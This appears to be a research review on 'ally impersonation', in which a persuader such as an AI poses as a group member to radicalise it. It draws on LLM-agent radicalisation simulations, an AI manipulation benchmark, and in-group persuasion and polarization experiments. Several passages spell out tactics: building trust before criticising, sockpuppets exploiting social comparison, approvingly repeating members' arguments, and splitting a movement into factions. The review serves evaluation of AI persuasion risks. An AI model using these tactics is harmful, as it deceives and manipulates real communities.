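### One chatbot trying to radicalise another

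Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, directly studied influence that makes its targets more extreme. They created 3,309 simulated people, each based on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Each simulated person was described by traits including age, religion, work, income, trust in other people and political views. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, played both the targets and an influencer who talked to them.

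The influencer first chatted with the target until it identified a belief that mattered to the target. The target then named a related belief and chose the statement that resonated with it least from a list of ten. Next, the influencer either reinforced the important belief, which the researchers call resonance, or promoted the unimportant one, which they call persuasion. In both cases it tried to make the target more extreme. A control influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

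Each conversation lasted 30 turns, and the target answered a questionnaire every five turns. The researchers left the questionnaires out of the target's conversation history so that the questions couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. This is an advantage over experiments with people, who would remember being asked whether they would go to war for a belief.

The questionnaire had six outcomes:

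- how important the belief was to the target
- how much warmer the target felt towards the belief's supporters than towards its opponents (affective polarization)
- how much money the target would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war to defend the belief

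Unlike a single opinion scale, these questions can register extremising influence on a target who already agrees completely.

Reinforcing an important belief and promoting an unimportant one both made the targets more extreme than the control did on all six outcomes. Reinforcing an important belief had the larger effect on every outcome. Promoting an unimportant belief increased support for violent protest only slightly, and only after about ten turns. The paper shows these effects in graphs but gives no table of their sizes.

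To compare the two, the researchers used a difference in differences:

Δ = (R<sub>U</sub> − R<sub>C</sub>) − (P<sub>U</sub> − P<sub>C</sub>)

R and P are the average answers under resonance and persuasion. U stands for an influencer free to use any tactic, and C for the neutral control. Suppose the average importance rating under resonance is 4.6 with the influencer and 4.0 with the control, while under persuasion it is 2.5 with the influencer and 2.2 with the control. Then Δ = (4.6 − 4.0) − (2.5 − 2.2) = 0.3, so reinforcing the important belief had the larger effect. Subtracting the control ratings is meant to remove the advantage that important beliefs have at the start.

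Seckin and colleagues report that Δ was already above zero at the start of the conversation, which they attribute to the targets caring more about the important belief from the outset. But a higher starting point should appear in both R<sub>U</sub> and R<sub>C</sub> and cancel out. If the first measurement came before the influencer had said anything persuasive, Δ should have been about zero. Either the influence had begun by then, or the groups differed in some way the formula doesn't correct for.

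### Would anyone go to war for mountains?

The larger problem is the choice of unimportant beliefs, which included that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, that violets are more appealing than roses, and that tea is more relaxing than coffee. The important beliefs were about things like financial hardship at home or the value of satisfying work. It's not surprising that a simulated person would give more money and time to the important ones.

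So the experiment changed both how much the target cared about the belief and how serious the subject was. The controls can't separate the two, because they show how people talk about violets without any pressure but not how far anyone could plausibly be pushed on the subject. However, important beliefs start higher on the importance scale and so have less room to rise, which makes their larger effect on that outcome more impressive.

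A fairer comparison would use the same beliefs in both conditions. The researchers could take a belief that one target considers important, such as the value of satisfying work, and have the influencer promote it to another target who is indifferent. If reinforcement still worked better, that would be much stronger evidence that existing commitment explains the difference.

Even then, the experiment wouldn't compare extremising influence with conversion. Promoting an unimportant belief about violets to someone who has never thought about them isn't the same as moving a supporter of the other party towards a position they reject.

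The targets may also have copied their partner. The influencer's instructions gave it a fixed, extreme position, including how warmly it felt towards each side, how many hours it spent on the belief and how much money it gave. Three of the six outcomes measured these same things in the target. If the influencer mentioned its own figures, the target may have repeated something close to them. The instructions printed in the paper set no such figures for violence or war, so direct copying is a weaker explanation for those outcomes.

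To check whether the numbers had merely drifted upwards, Seckin and colleagues also asked the target in the resonance condition about its related belief and the unimportant one. Answers about the related belief moved with those about the important belief, while answers about the unimportant one stayed fairly low and stable. This is good evidence against a general drift, but weaker evidence that the targets have connected belief systems like those of people, because some of the pairs were almost the same statement. For example, one target's important belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

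The researchers also compared eight versions of the influencer in the resonance condition. Seven were each given a set tactic, such as flattery, agreement or criticism of the belief's opponents, and the eighth was free to choose. All had some effect, but none was best on every outcome. Agreement and criticism of opponents come closest to what a false ally would do, although the influencer never had to claim that it belonged to the target's group.

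Criticising opponents produced the largest increases in time commitment and acceptance of violence, but an unexpectedly small increase in affective polarization. The researchers read the explanations and found that some agents had confused supporters with opponents. In about 4.3% of the conversations that used this tactic, the target ended up warmer towards the belief's opponents. Once they removed these cases, the anomaly disappeared. Though rare, this error matters for a test of ally impersonation, which depends on the target correctly identifying its own side.

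The main pattern also appeared with another small model, Qwen3-8B, and remained after the researchers removed answers in which the target said it was an AI. Such answers made up 6–8% of the total by the end of the resonance conversations. But the results for willingness to go to war changed when the researchers reworded the question.

Seckin and colleagues say plainly that AI agents aren't models of humans and that they studied the vulnerability of the agents themselves. That vulnerability could matter a lot if people let personalised agents spend money or choose information for them. For research on how people are persuaded, though, the experiment is mainly useful as a source of ideas about what to measure.

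### Simulated groups that settled in the middle

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, got a very different result from group discussions. A generative agent-based model is a simulation in which language models play individuals who interact, so researchers can see what happens to the whole group. Liu and colleagues based one simulation on Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni's 1969 experiment on group polarization, the tendency of discussion to move a group's opinions further in the direction the group already favours.

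Each simulated group had four members, who rated their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3, talked until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings again. If the group had polarized, its average would have moved further in the direction it already leaned.

While setting up the simulation, the researchers tried three sets of starting opinions, running each 12 times, and none produced polarization. Groups with starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5, instead moved 0.58 points towards the centre of the scale.

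This figure is easy to overstate, because the average shift was only −0.09 points in the main experiment, where Liu and colleagues used the same starting ratings with 24 combinations of language model and wording. The shifts varied so much between combinations (a standard deviation of 0.56) that this average can't be distinguished from zero. So the groups didn't reliably become more moderate, but they didn't polarize either. In 21 of the 24 baseline runs, the final average was between 1 and 2.

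The researchers then gave the participants traits that might produce polarization, such as caring about the question or preferring to speak their minds. None of the four traits expected to increase polarization reliably did so. Participants who preferred to speak their minds took 6.2 speaking turns per discussion, up from 2.5, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Only a reluctance to hold up the group had a clear effect, lowering the average shift by 0.23 points, as the researchers had predicted.

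### Agents that give way

Simulated people became more extreme in one of the two studies and stayed near the middle in the other. One possible explanation for both results is that language models tend to give way to whoever they are talking to.

Suppose that in every reply an agent moves a fraction *a* of the way towards its partner's position. If the target starts at 1.5 on Liu and colleagues' scale and the influencer never moves from 3, then after *n* replies the target is at

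3 − 1.5 × (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>

With *a* = 0.1, the target reaches about 2.7 after fifteen replies. It looks radicalised, but it has only accommodated a partner that doesn't change its position.

If four such agents start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the average of the other three, the agent at 0 moves up by 2*a* and the agent at 3 moves down by 2*a*. The agents at 1 and 2 also move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The group's average therefore stays at 1.5 while its members move closer together. Roughly the same thing happened in most of the simulated discussions.

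Neither study tested this explanation, and it can't account for some results, such as the movement of 0.58 points towards the centre. Seckin and colleagues' neutral influencer was also instructed to spend no time or money on the belief, yet the targets who talked to it stayed fairly stable instead of following it down to zero. But the neutral influencer may not have mentioned these figures, whereas an enthusiastic one had good reason to. An influencer that argued for moderation would provide a simple check. If the targets became moderate as easily as they became extreme, the original experiment probably measured compliance rather than a particular weakness for extreme views.

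In an evaluation like Anthropic's, simulated users could make a campaign look either more or less effective than it would be with real people. Simulated users who give way to anyone would make almost any campaign look effective. But if they also tend to compromise with each other, they might calm down after a divisive message that would set real people arguing for weeks. A tester therefore can't correct the simulated result by discounting it by a fixed amount.

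Liu and colleagues' other simulations suggest that agents may respond more to their written descriptions than to each other. In one, 16 agents repeatedly decided how much to give to a shared project, and between rounds they saw what others had given. Describing the agents as people who tend to copy those around them raised average contributions by 1.76 credits. But most of that increase was already there in the first round, before the agents had seen any contributions, when they gave an average of 7.3 credits compared with 5.7 in the baseline.

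Small changes in wording also had large effects. In another simulation about contributions, adding a sentence that described participants as people who give about as much as they expect others to give made them contribute 12.0 percentage points more often. Moving that sentence from the end of the description to near the beginning removed 7.9 of those points. A simulated voter's party also comes only from its description, so a tester would have to vary the wording widely before concluding that a persuader's claim to share that party had any effect.

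Liu and colleagues recommend using simulations to compare and refine explanations before testing them on people, but don't treat the results as direct evidence about those people. A study of false allies could use simulated targets in the same way, to check whether a questionnaire detects growing hostility or whether the persuader stays in character for 30 turns. These simulations can't establish how many real members of a movement would be deceived.

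### Rankings that change with the task

Even if simulated targets behaved realistically, a model's result on one task might not predict its result on another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six simulated settings, with 13,590 scenarios in all. In one setting, a seller answered questions about a product that might be defective. In another, a debater argued for a false claim to simulated jurors. The other four involved bargaining, contributions to a common pool, a hiring-style committee and sorting someone's email.

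The researchers ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of the first five settings, using scenarios whose instructions permitted manipulation. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average across the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most often in the debate did so least often as a seller.

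With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain. Chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.45, positive or negative, between two unrelated rankings. The average correlation is therefore more informative than the correlation for any one pair, and a larger set of models might reveal some consistency that this study missed. Even so, the study gives testers good reason not to rely on one general manipulation score.

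The result doesn't apply straightforwardly to Anthropic's evaluation. In the September table, the four Claude models rank in nearly the same order in both scenarios, with only Mythos 5 and Opus 5 switching positions. But both scenarios use the same mock platforms, and they measure how well a model without most of its refusals can run a campaign. Zaman and colleagues mostly measured models' tendency to mislead, in settings that differ much more from one another.

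The committee is the closest of their settings to ally impersonation, because one member secretly favours a candidate among four neutral evaluators. But the main measure is how far that member's private ratings favour the candidate before the discussion starts, so a high score shows that the model is biased, not that it persuaded the rest of the committee.

The debate does measure changes in the jurors' beliefs. The strongest influence on those changes was how far the jurors already leaned towards or away from the false claim, which mattered about four times as much as the next factor, the reward for winning. A test of false allies would therefore have to record what each target believed beforehand, even if the targets were simulated.

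## Experiments on messages from in-group sources

Psychologists were measuring how a speaker's group membership affects persuasion long before chatbots existed. In the standard experiment, everyone reads the same message, and the researchers vary only the person or group they attribute it to. Because they assign the attribution at random, a reliable difference in opinion afterwards must come from the attribution. These experiments used human sources, or sources that participants believed were human, but they are the best guide to how much influence a persuader gains by falsely claiming to be on the target's side.

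### Two routes to agreement

Readers may treat an in-group source as a shortcut, accepting the message's position without looking hard at the reasons because they assume that people like them usually want the same things. The source can also make them pay more attention, because a fellow member's message seems more likely to be worth reading. Persuasion then depends on the quality of the arguments. Researchers can separate the two routes by giving some people a strong version of the message and others a weak one. Readers who take the shortcut should accept either version, while careful readers should accept only the strong one.

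Two 1990 studies by Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion, summarised in Wyer's *Selective Self-Categorization* (2010), found that group loyalty doesn't work mainly as a shortcut. On whether colleges should stop using the SAT, an admissions test, students were more persuaded by a student at their own university than by one at another. Mackie and colleagues concluded that people think harder about in-group messages, and so accept the group's position more readily when the arguments are strong.

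Two years later, Mackie and other colleagues found that people read the in-group's arguments closely when they don't yet know which position the message will take. If they know it beforehand, they tend to accept the message without much scrutiny. A false ally with poor arguments might therefore do best to announce the group's supposed position before arguing for it.

Wyer's own experiment tested whether the group has to be relevant to the topic. The participants were 95 University of Illinois students, 39 Republicans and 56 Democrats. Each read a strong message that Wyer attributed to either their own party or the other party. It argued for or against legalising euthanasia, or for or against lengthening a college degree from four years to five. Participants then rated their support from −3 to +3.

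After the message in favour of euthanasia, average support was 1.69 when the message came from the participant's own party and −0.88 when it came from the other party. After the message against euthanasia, average support was 0.00 when the source was the participant's own party and 1.75 when it was the other. These gaps of 1.70 and 1.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) are very large for a change of label, though each average comes from only about a dozen people. On the length of a degree, the label made no significant difference. So a persuader posing as an ally has to claim membership of a group that is relevant to the issue. A fake Republican, for example, may have no special influence over Republicans on a question unrelated to party.

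Everyone in this experiment read the message with a label, so part of the gap may come from people rejecting what the other party said. A false ally's alternative is often to post anonymously, which wouldn't provoke that rejection. The gap may therefore overstate how much a false ally gains by posing as a member of the target's side.

### A harsh welfare policy that liberals liked

Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) included the missing comparison in some of its experiments. Cohen recruited students with strong party loyalties and gave them an invented newspaper report about either a generous or a stringent welfare policy. The generous policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The stringent policy paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. The report stated that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House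 Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse.

The first study analysed answers from 72 students, who rated the policy from 1 to 7. Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they opposed it. Whether the policy suited the students' ideology made no detectable difference to their ratings.

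The second study (54 liberals) and the third (31 conservatives, three of whom Cohen later excluded) added groups that read about the policies without learning the parties' positions. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who rated which policy | No party information | With party information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, stringent policy | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favour) | +1.69 |
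| Liberals, generous policy | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favour) | −1.55 |
| Conservatives, generous policy | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favour) | +2.00 |
| Conservatives, stringent policy | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favour) | −1.14 |

The first and third rows suggest that support from one's own party has a large effect by itself, and that hostility to the other side doesn't fully explain Cohen's effect. The comparison doesn't completely separate party support from hostility, because a report that Democrats supported a policy also told readers that Republicans mostly didn't.

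Cohen didn't hold the message completely fixed either, because the reports quoted politicians from both parties and the quotations changed along with the label. He therefore ran a smaller study with 29 liberals and no quotations. Their average rating of the generous policy was 5.20 without party information and 4.07 when they learned that Democrats opposed it, so the label alone made a difference of more than a point.

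Cohen found no sign in the third study that the party label worked by making students stop reading. Students with and without party information said they had read about equally closely and remembered about ten details each, though 28 people are too few to rule out a modest drop in effort. Cohen thinks people go on reading carefully but interpret the policy to fit the party's position. The third study gave this idea little support, since students' listed thoughts didn't become more favourable to the policy their party backed. In a fourth study, however, the label changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they saw in it.

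The students mostly denied that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the policy's details 5.7 out of 7 as a reason for their opinion, their own philosophy of government 5.9, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.3. Anyone testing ally impersonation should therefore not rely on asking targets whether the speaker's identity swayed them.

### One president, two directions

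Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, used real statements by Donald Trump. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions, so they could truthfully attribute either kind to him and see whether people followed. This addresses a possible objection to Cohen's study, that the students trusted an invented endorsement because they had nothing else to go on.

Many people accepted Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, Trump supporters, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to do so. The result for conservatives is surprising because a firm ideology should have protected them against the liberal statements. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle does. Cohen, by contrast, found no sign that liberals who knew more about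 welfare were less influenced by their party, though a study with a sample of 54 could easily have missed a difference.

Trump and the lawmakers in Cohen's reports aren't ordinary members of their parties, however. When a leader takes a position, supporters learn something about what the party will do, as well as what one member thinks. A newcomer in a group chat has no such authority, so these experiments probably overstate what a persuader posing as an ordinary member could achieve with a single message.

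*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* found smaller effects in an experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The experiment randomly varied several features of a message, including the messenger's party. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger 1.03 points more than a Democratic one on a scale from 0 to 10, but supported the technology only 0.37 points more. Among Democrats, a messenger from their own party raised trust by 1.26 points and support by 0.41. In both parties, the effect on trust was about three times the effect on support. A false ally who stays in a group for months could build that trust first and use it later, which an experiment with a single message can't measure.

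A party label can also backfire. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic in which partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarized responses. This is a serious drawback for a public health campaign, which has to address everyone at once, but less of a problem for an impostor in a private chat that supporters of the other party don't see.

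### Arguments against one's own leader

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether party loyalty stops people from listening to the other side's arguments. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes the experiment. In September 2021, more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden rated their opinions on several of 24 issues on a seven-point scale. Before each answer, they saw their party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. Some Trump voters, for example, read that the CIA had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence.

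If loyalty makes people deaf to arguments, the message should have less effect on those who have also seen their leader's position. The test compares two differences:

(both − leader's position only) and (message only − neither)

Suppose average support for a policy is 5.0 among people who see neither the message nor the leader's position, 4.6 among those who see only the message, and 5.4 among those who see only the leader's position. If people who see both average 5.0, the message has lowered support by 0.4 with or without the leader's position, so that position hasn't weakened the message's effect. If they average 5.3, the message has lowered support by only 0.1, so loyalty to the leader has cancelled most of its effect.

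In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's (2023) experiments, leaders' positions influenced people's opinions, but the messages had about as much effect with those positions as without them. Rand's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under several additional checks.

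Tappin's result seems to contradict Cohen's finding that a policy's content stopped mattering once people knew their party's position. But Cohen's readers had to judge for themselves what $250 a month would mean for a poor family, while Tappin's read a paragraph explaining what was wrong with their leader's view. Clear information may explain the difference. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that people given clear policy information relied less on party cues, but that encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect.

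The political setting also differed. Cohen described a Congress in which the parties were almost completely opposed. In two experiments on immigration and energy, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that polarization among politicians makes people rely more on party endorsements and less on arguments. Hostility between ordinary partisans may have a similar effect, judging by the title of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*. If so, outsiders may find it harder to correct a false ally's claims once the ally has made the group angrier at its opponents.

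Tappin and colleagues' result has a possible weakness that reanalysing the same data can't fix. Many Trump voters presumably already knew Trump's position on waterboarding. Those who weren't told it may have had it in mind anyway, which would make the two differences look more alike than they should. Cohen avoided this problem by inventing a policy.

The studies disagree more about the explanation than about the facts. All three research teams found that party cues influence opinions. Cohen thinks the group defines what a policy means to its members, while Tappin and colleagues think a cue is useful information that people weigh against other information. Under either view, a group is vulnerable to an impostor, because an impostor's opinion is misleading evidence however carefully people weigh it.

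### Criticism from inside the group

Divisive influence often takes the form of criticism, such as the complaint that a group's leaders have gone soft. People tend to tolerate criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider, which is called the intergroup sensitivity effect. The thesis *Moderators of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* traces the term to a 2002 paper by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues. In one of their experiments, Australians read negative comments about Australia from a speaker described as either Australian or foreign. They tolerated the comments surprisingly well when the speaker was described as Australian.

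*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) reports three experiments on why people accept criticism of their group more readily from members than from outsiders. Members may know the group better, or listeners may credit members with better motives, expecting them to want the group to improve. This and later work by Hornsey's team mainly supports the second explanation, since people see criticism from members as more constructive. A persuader who poses as a member exploits this assumption of good motives.

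According to Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, most of the classic studies had too few participants and relied on self-reports that had no consequences. Their own larger, preregistered experiment again found hostile reactions to outside critics. It also found a stronger version of the effect among bystanders, who objected when an outsider criticised a group the bystanders didn't belong to. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the experiment as a successful replication of an earlier study of these reactions.

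The bystanders' reaction suggests that the effect comes partly from a social norm against outsiders criticising a group, which many people hold even when their own pride isn't at stake. An impostor who passes as a member avoids this objection from all readers, including those outside the group.

*Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (2022) describes ten later experiments that also measured behavior, comparing responses to identical criticism from group members and outsiders. In five of them, with 656 participants in total, people were more inclined to put off their own tasks to argue with an outside critic than with a fellow member. In the other five, with 787 participants, they paid more to punish the outsider. A persuader posing as a group member avoids much of this resistance, which may help it more than any added persuasiveness.

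The effect has limits. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) found it among Black, white and Latino students, but white students responded more warmly to praise from someone of another race than from a white person. People can also tolerate a critic without following their advice. In a 2015 study by Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton, criticism from outsiders did more than criticism from members to strengthen people's intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, apparently because it made people worry about their group's image.

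The member's advantage should also shrink when others doubt the critic's loyalty. If people tolerate criticism because they assume the critic wants to help, they have little reason to tolerate it from someone they suspect of working for the other side. A new account that only attacks the leadership invites this suspicion, and even a sincere member who did the same might invite it. An impostor would therefore do better to be useful for a while before criticising anyone. Participants in the experiments above were mostly told who belonged to which group, so the results provide little evidence about how quickly such doubts arise.

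One theory predicts that groups judge their own dissenters more harshly than they judge outsiders. Six recent experiments in France and the United States found no substantial difference, so a critic from inside the group may not face an extra penalty.

### White and Black accounts that objected to a slur

The experiments described so far took place in surveys or laboratories, where participants had agreed to take part. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, instead used invented accounts on Twitter. The subjects were 242 white men who regularly used offensive language and had tweeted an anti-Black slur at another user. Munger randomly assigned some of them to a control group and replied to the others from an invented account, reminding them that such language hurts real people.

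Munger used the same wording in every message but varied the accounts that sent it. Each account had a cartoon portrait and a name that identified its owner as a white or a Black man. Some had no more than 10 followers, and others had 500 to 550, most of whom Munger had bought. The white accounts were a mild form of ally impersonation, since they passed off a researcher's account as that of an ordinary white man who disapproved. Only three of the 242 men accused an account of being a bot.

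Only rebukes from the white accounts with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Over the first week, the men who received these rebukes used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. The reduction was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months it was no longer significant. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the rebuke.

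The result suggests that group membership and status work together, and that an impostor can buy the appearance of status cheaply. But only one of the four results was significant, which doesn't prove that this kind of account worked better than the others, especially with about 50 men in each group. Munger also counted men whose tweets were no longer available as having stopped using the slur. When he assumed instead that they had carried on as before, the estimates were only slightly smaller.

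The reduction appeared only among the 158 men who were anonymous, showing neither their name nor their face. Among the other 84, those rebuked by a Black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 times a day more than the control group in the first week. Munger had expected anonymous users to care less about what their group thought, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

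Rebukes seem to work more generally. Simply Psychology's *Does confronting prejudice reduce intergroup bias* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which confronting people about prejudice reduced bias by about half a standard deviation. Munger's *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility*, a later study of uncivil political tweets, argues that shared identity is the main reason people adopt a new norm from such accounts.

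Munger's experiment shows that a message from an apparent in-group member can restrain people as well as inflame them. A member who says "we don't do that" may be harder to dismiss than an outsider saying the same thing. But an apparent member may not have as much influence when urging people to break the law for a cause, since that is different from telling them to stop a behaviour that most people condemn.

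### Further in the same direction

Most of these experiments test whether people will accept an unexpected policy, tolerate criticism or stop doing something. They rarely test whether a fellow member can push someone further in the direction they already lean. In his second study, Cohen left out the condition in which Democrats supported the generous policy, because he expected a ceiling effect to hide any change.

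But liberals who saw no party information rated that policy only 4.75 out of 7, so their ratings could have risen much further. In the first study, liberals who learned that Democrats supported the same policy rated it 5.22, about half a point higher. Conservatives rated the stringent policy 4.57 without party information (in a small additional group) and 4.86 with Republican support. These comparisons are rough because they involve different students from different studies, but the gaps are much smaller than the increases of 1.69 and 2.00 points when a party supported a policy its members would normally dislike.

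A plausible reason is that people learned nothing new from an endorsement they expected. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) found a similar pattern in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*. They played people speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Trump, and compared the effects with those of an actor's recordings of the same words. The president's identity added to the effect of the words only when he delivered an unexpected message to supporters of his own party.

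If this applies to ordinary members, an impostor may gain more from criticising the group's leaders than from repeating its slogans, because criticism from a member is more surprising. A call for violence from a seemingly moderate member would also be surprising. None of these experiments tested either case with an impostor.

The experiments also measured a narrow range of outcomes, mostly opinions about a policy or reactions to a critic. We can't tell from these results whether a fellow member's message would make people more certain, more hostile to the other side or more willing to accept dangerous tactics, or what would happen once people started discussing the message with each other.

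## Experiments on how like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who already agree discuss a subject, they usually come to hold their shared view more strongly. This is called group polarization, a slightly misleading name because the group doesn't split into two camps. A false ally may only have to start the conversation, since the real members will do much of the persuading themselves.

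This research began in 1961, when James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked people what chance of success a risky choice needed before they would recommend it to an imaginary person. Groups mostly recommended bigger risks than their members had alone. Later researchers found dilemmas on which discussion made people more cautious, such as whether a father of two with no savings should sell his life insurance to buy shares. In both cases, discussion pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports that more than 200 studies had found this effect.

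### De Gaulle, Americans and race

Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment, which Liu and colleagues simulated, moved the research from gambles to political attitudes. The participants were 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. They rated statements about President Charles de Gaulle or about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3, then discussed each statement in a small group until the group agreed on a rating.

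The students' average rating of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 before the discussion to about 1.2 after it, while their rating of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. These figures come from *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of the early experiments by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973). Brauer (2001) points out that the students' individual judgments had also shifted, so they weren't just giving way to reach a decision. But the shifts were small, and "more extreme" here only means further from the middle of the scale.

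A year later, David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high school students by how racially prejudiced they were and had like-minded groups discuss racial issues, such as whether property rights should take priority over open housing. The groups didn't have to agree. On a scale from −9 to +9, where lower scores meant more prejudice, the low-prejudice groups rose from 2.94 to 3.41. The high-prejudice groups started between −1 and −2 and fell to −3.01. The gap between them grew from less than 5 points to 6.4. Students who answered twice without a discussion showed no such change.

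### When the group hardens but its members don't

A group's average can become more extreme even if none of its members do. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with an invented group of four people who rate their opinions on a scale from −5 to +5.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | +5 | +5 |
| Member B | +2 | +2 |
| Member C | +1 | +1 |
| Member D | −2 | 0 |
| Group average | 1.5 | 2.0 |
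| Average distance from the middle | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Only D has moved, from mild opposition to neutrality. This shifts the group's average further from the middle, even though its members are now, on average, closer to the middle. Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the published effect came from dissenters like D moving toward the majority, because they heard more arguments from that side or felt pressure to conform. In one 1966 data set, the groups' positions became more extreme while the individual members' positions did not.

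Myers and Bishop did find that individuals became more extreme in a 1971 experiment that used only topics on which people already leaned clearly to one side. This may happen mainly when nearly everyone in the group shares a clear opinion, which is more true of a protest movement than of a random group of students. A group average can't show whether a false ally has persuaded the last doubter or made the committed members more extreme.

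### Arguments, comparison and repetition

The best-supported explanation is that people learn new arguments from each other, mostly for the side they already favour. Suppose four people each know two arguments for a strike that the others don't, and all know the same argument against it. After talking, each could know eight arguments for the strike and still only one against. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tested this explanation by giving people new arguments without telling them what the others thought, and opinions still shifted. In Myers and Bishop's 1971 experiment, 76% of the arguments favoured the side most people had preferred at the start, and opinions tended to shift more in discussions where that share was higher.

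People also compare themselves with the rest of the group. Many like to think they hold the group's values a little more strongly than the average member, and discussion may reveal that they don't. Someone who thought she was among the bolder members may find that several others are just as bold, so she moves further to stay ahead. In some experiments, merely seeing how others had answered shifted people's opinions, though usually by less than a lively discussion did. Comparison seems to matter more for value judgments, such as how long a prison sentence should be, while arguments seem to matter more for factual questions, such as whether the defendant is guilty.

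A false ally can probably exploit social comparison more easily than argument. To persuade by argument, it has to find a new one that holds up among people who know the subject well. But five sockpuppet accounts can make a real member feel timid without giving any reasons, if each says it would go beyond a petition.

Brauer and colleagues found that groups also become more extreme because people talk themselves into stronger opinions. In an ordinary discussion people both speak and listen, so researchers can't tell which of the two changed their minds. Brauer and colleagues separated the effects of speaking and listening in an experiment with 140 students at the University of Colorado, in groups of four whose members were on the same side of five political issues. The students met in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue before changing partners. After 15 meetings, each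 student had stated an opinion on any given issue between zero and six times. The schedule kept this number almost unrelated to how often they had heard others discuss the issue.

Students who stated an opinion more often became more extreme on that issue, and the effect was larger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. A second experiment, in which some groups were told to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so, confirmed this. A model posing as an ally might therefore make a group more extreme by asking sympathetic questions and repeating the answers approvingly. A test that measured only the effect of arguments the model supplied would not detect this influence.

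Jessica Keating and colleagues had small groups of like-minded people discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. Afterwards, participants underestimated how much more extreme they had become because they misremembered their earlier opinions. This is another reason to record targets' opinions before the AI tries to persuade them.

### Moving towards the typical member

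Another explanation comes from self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s. When a group membership matters to people at that moment, they think of themselves less as individuals and more as members, and they adopt what they take to be the typical member's opinions. Hogg and Reid (2006), in *Social Identity, Self-Categorization, and the Communication of Group Norms*, explain that how people imagine the typical member depends on which other group they are comparing their own with. Vegetarians look different next to vegans than next to meat-eaters. A group that is thinking about its opponents tends to imagine a typical member who is further from those opponents than the average member is. Members then shift their opinions towards those of this imagined member, and the group polarizes.

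In 1986, Diane Mackie found that people who were thinking of themselves as members of a group perceived its position as more extreme, and moved their own views towards the position they perceived.

In 1990 Dominic Abrams and colleagues published experiments on group influence, one of which used something close to ally impersonation. Psychology students judged the lengths of lines alongside research assistants who posed as participants and gave wrong answers. The assistants had more influence when the researchers introduced them as fellow psychology students than as students of another subject. But their influence fell when people answered privately, so part of the conformity was probably public agreement without a change of mind. Hogg and Reid, by contrast, describe conformity to one's own group as a real change of mind.

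In another experiment, Abrams and colleagues had two subgroups discuss an issue together. When the difference between the subgroups was prominent, their opinions converged less. A false ally who wanted to stop a movement from compromising could likewise try to get members to see themselves as an old guard and a new generation.

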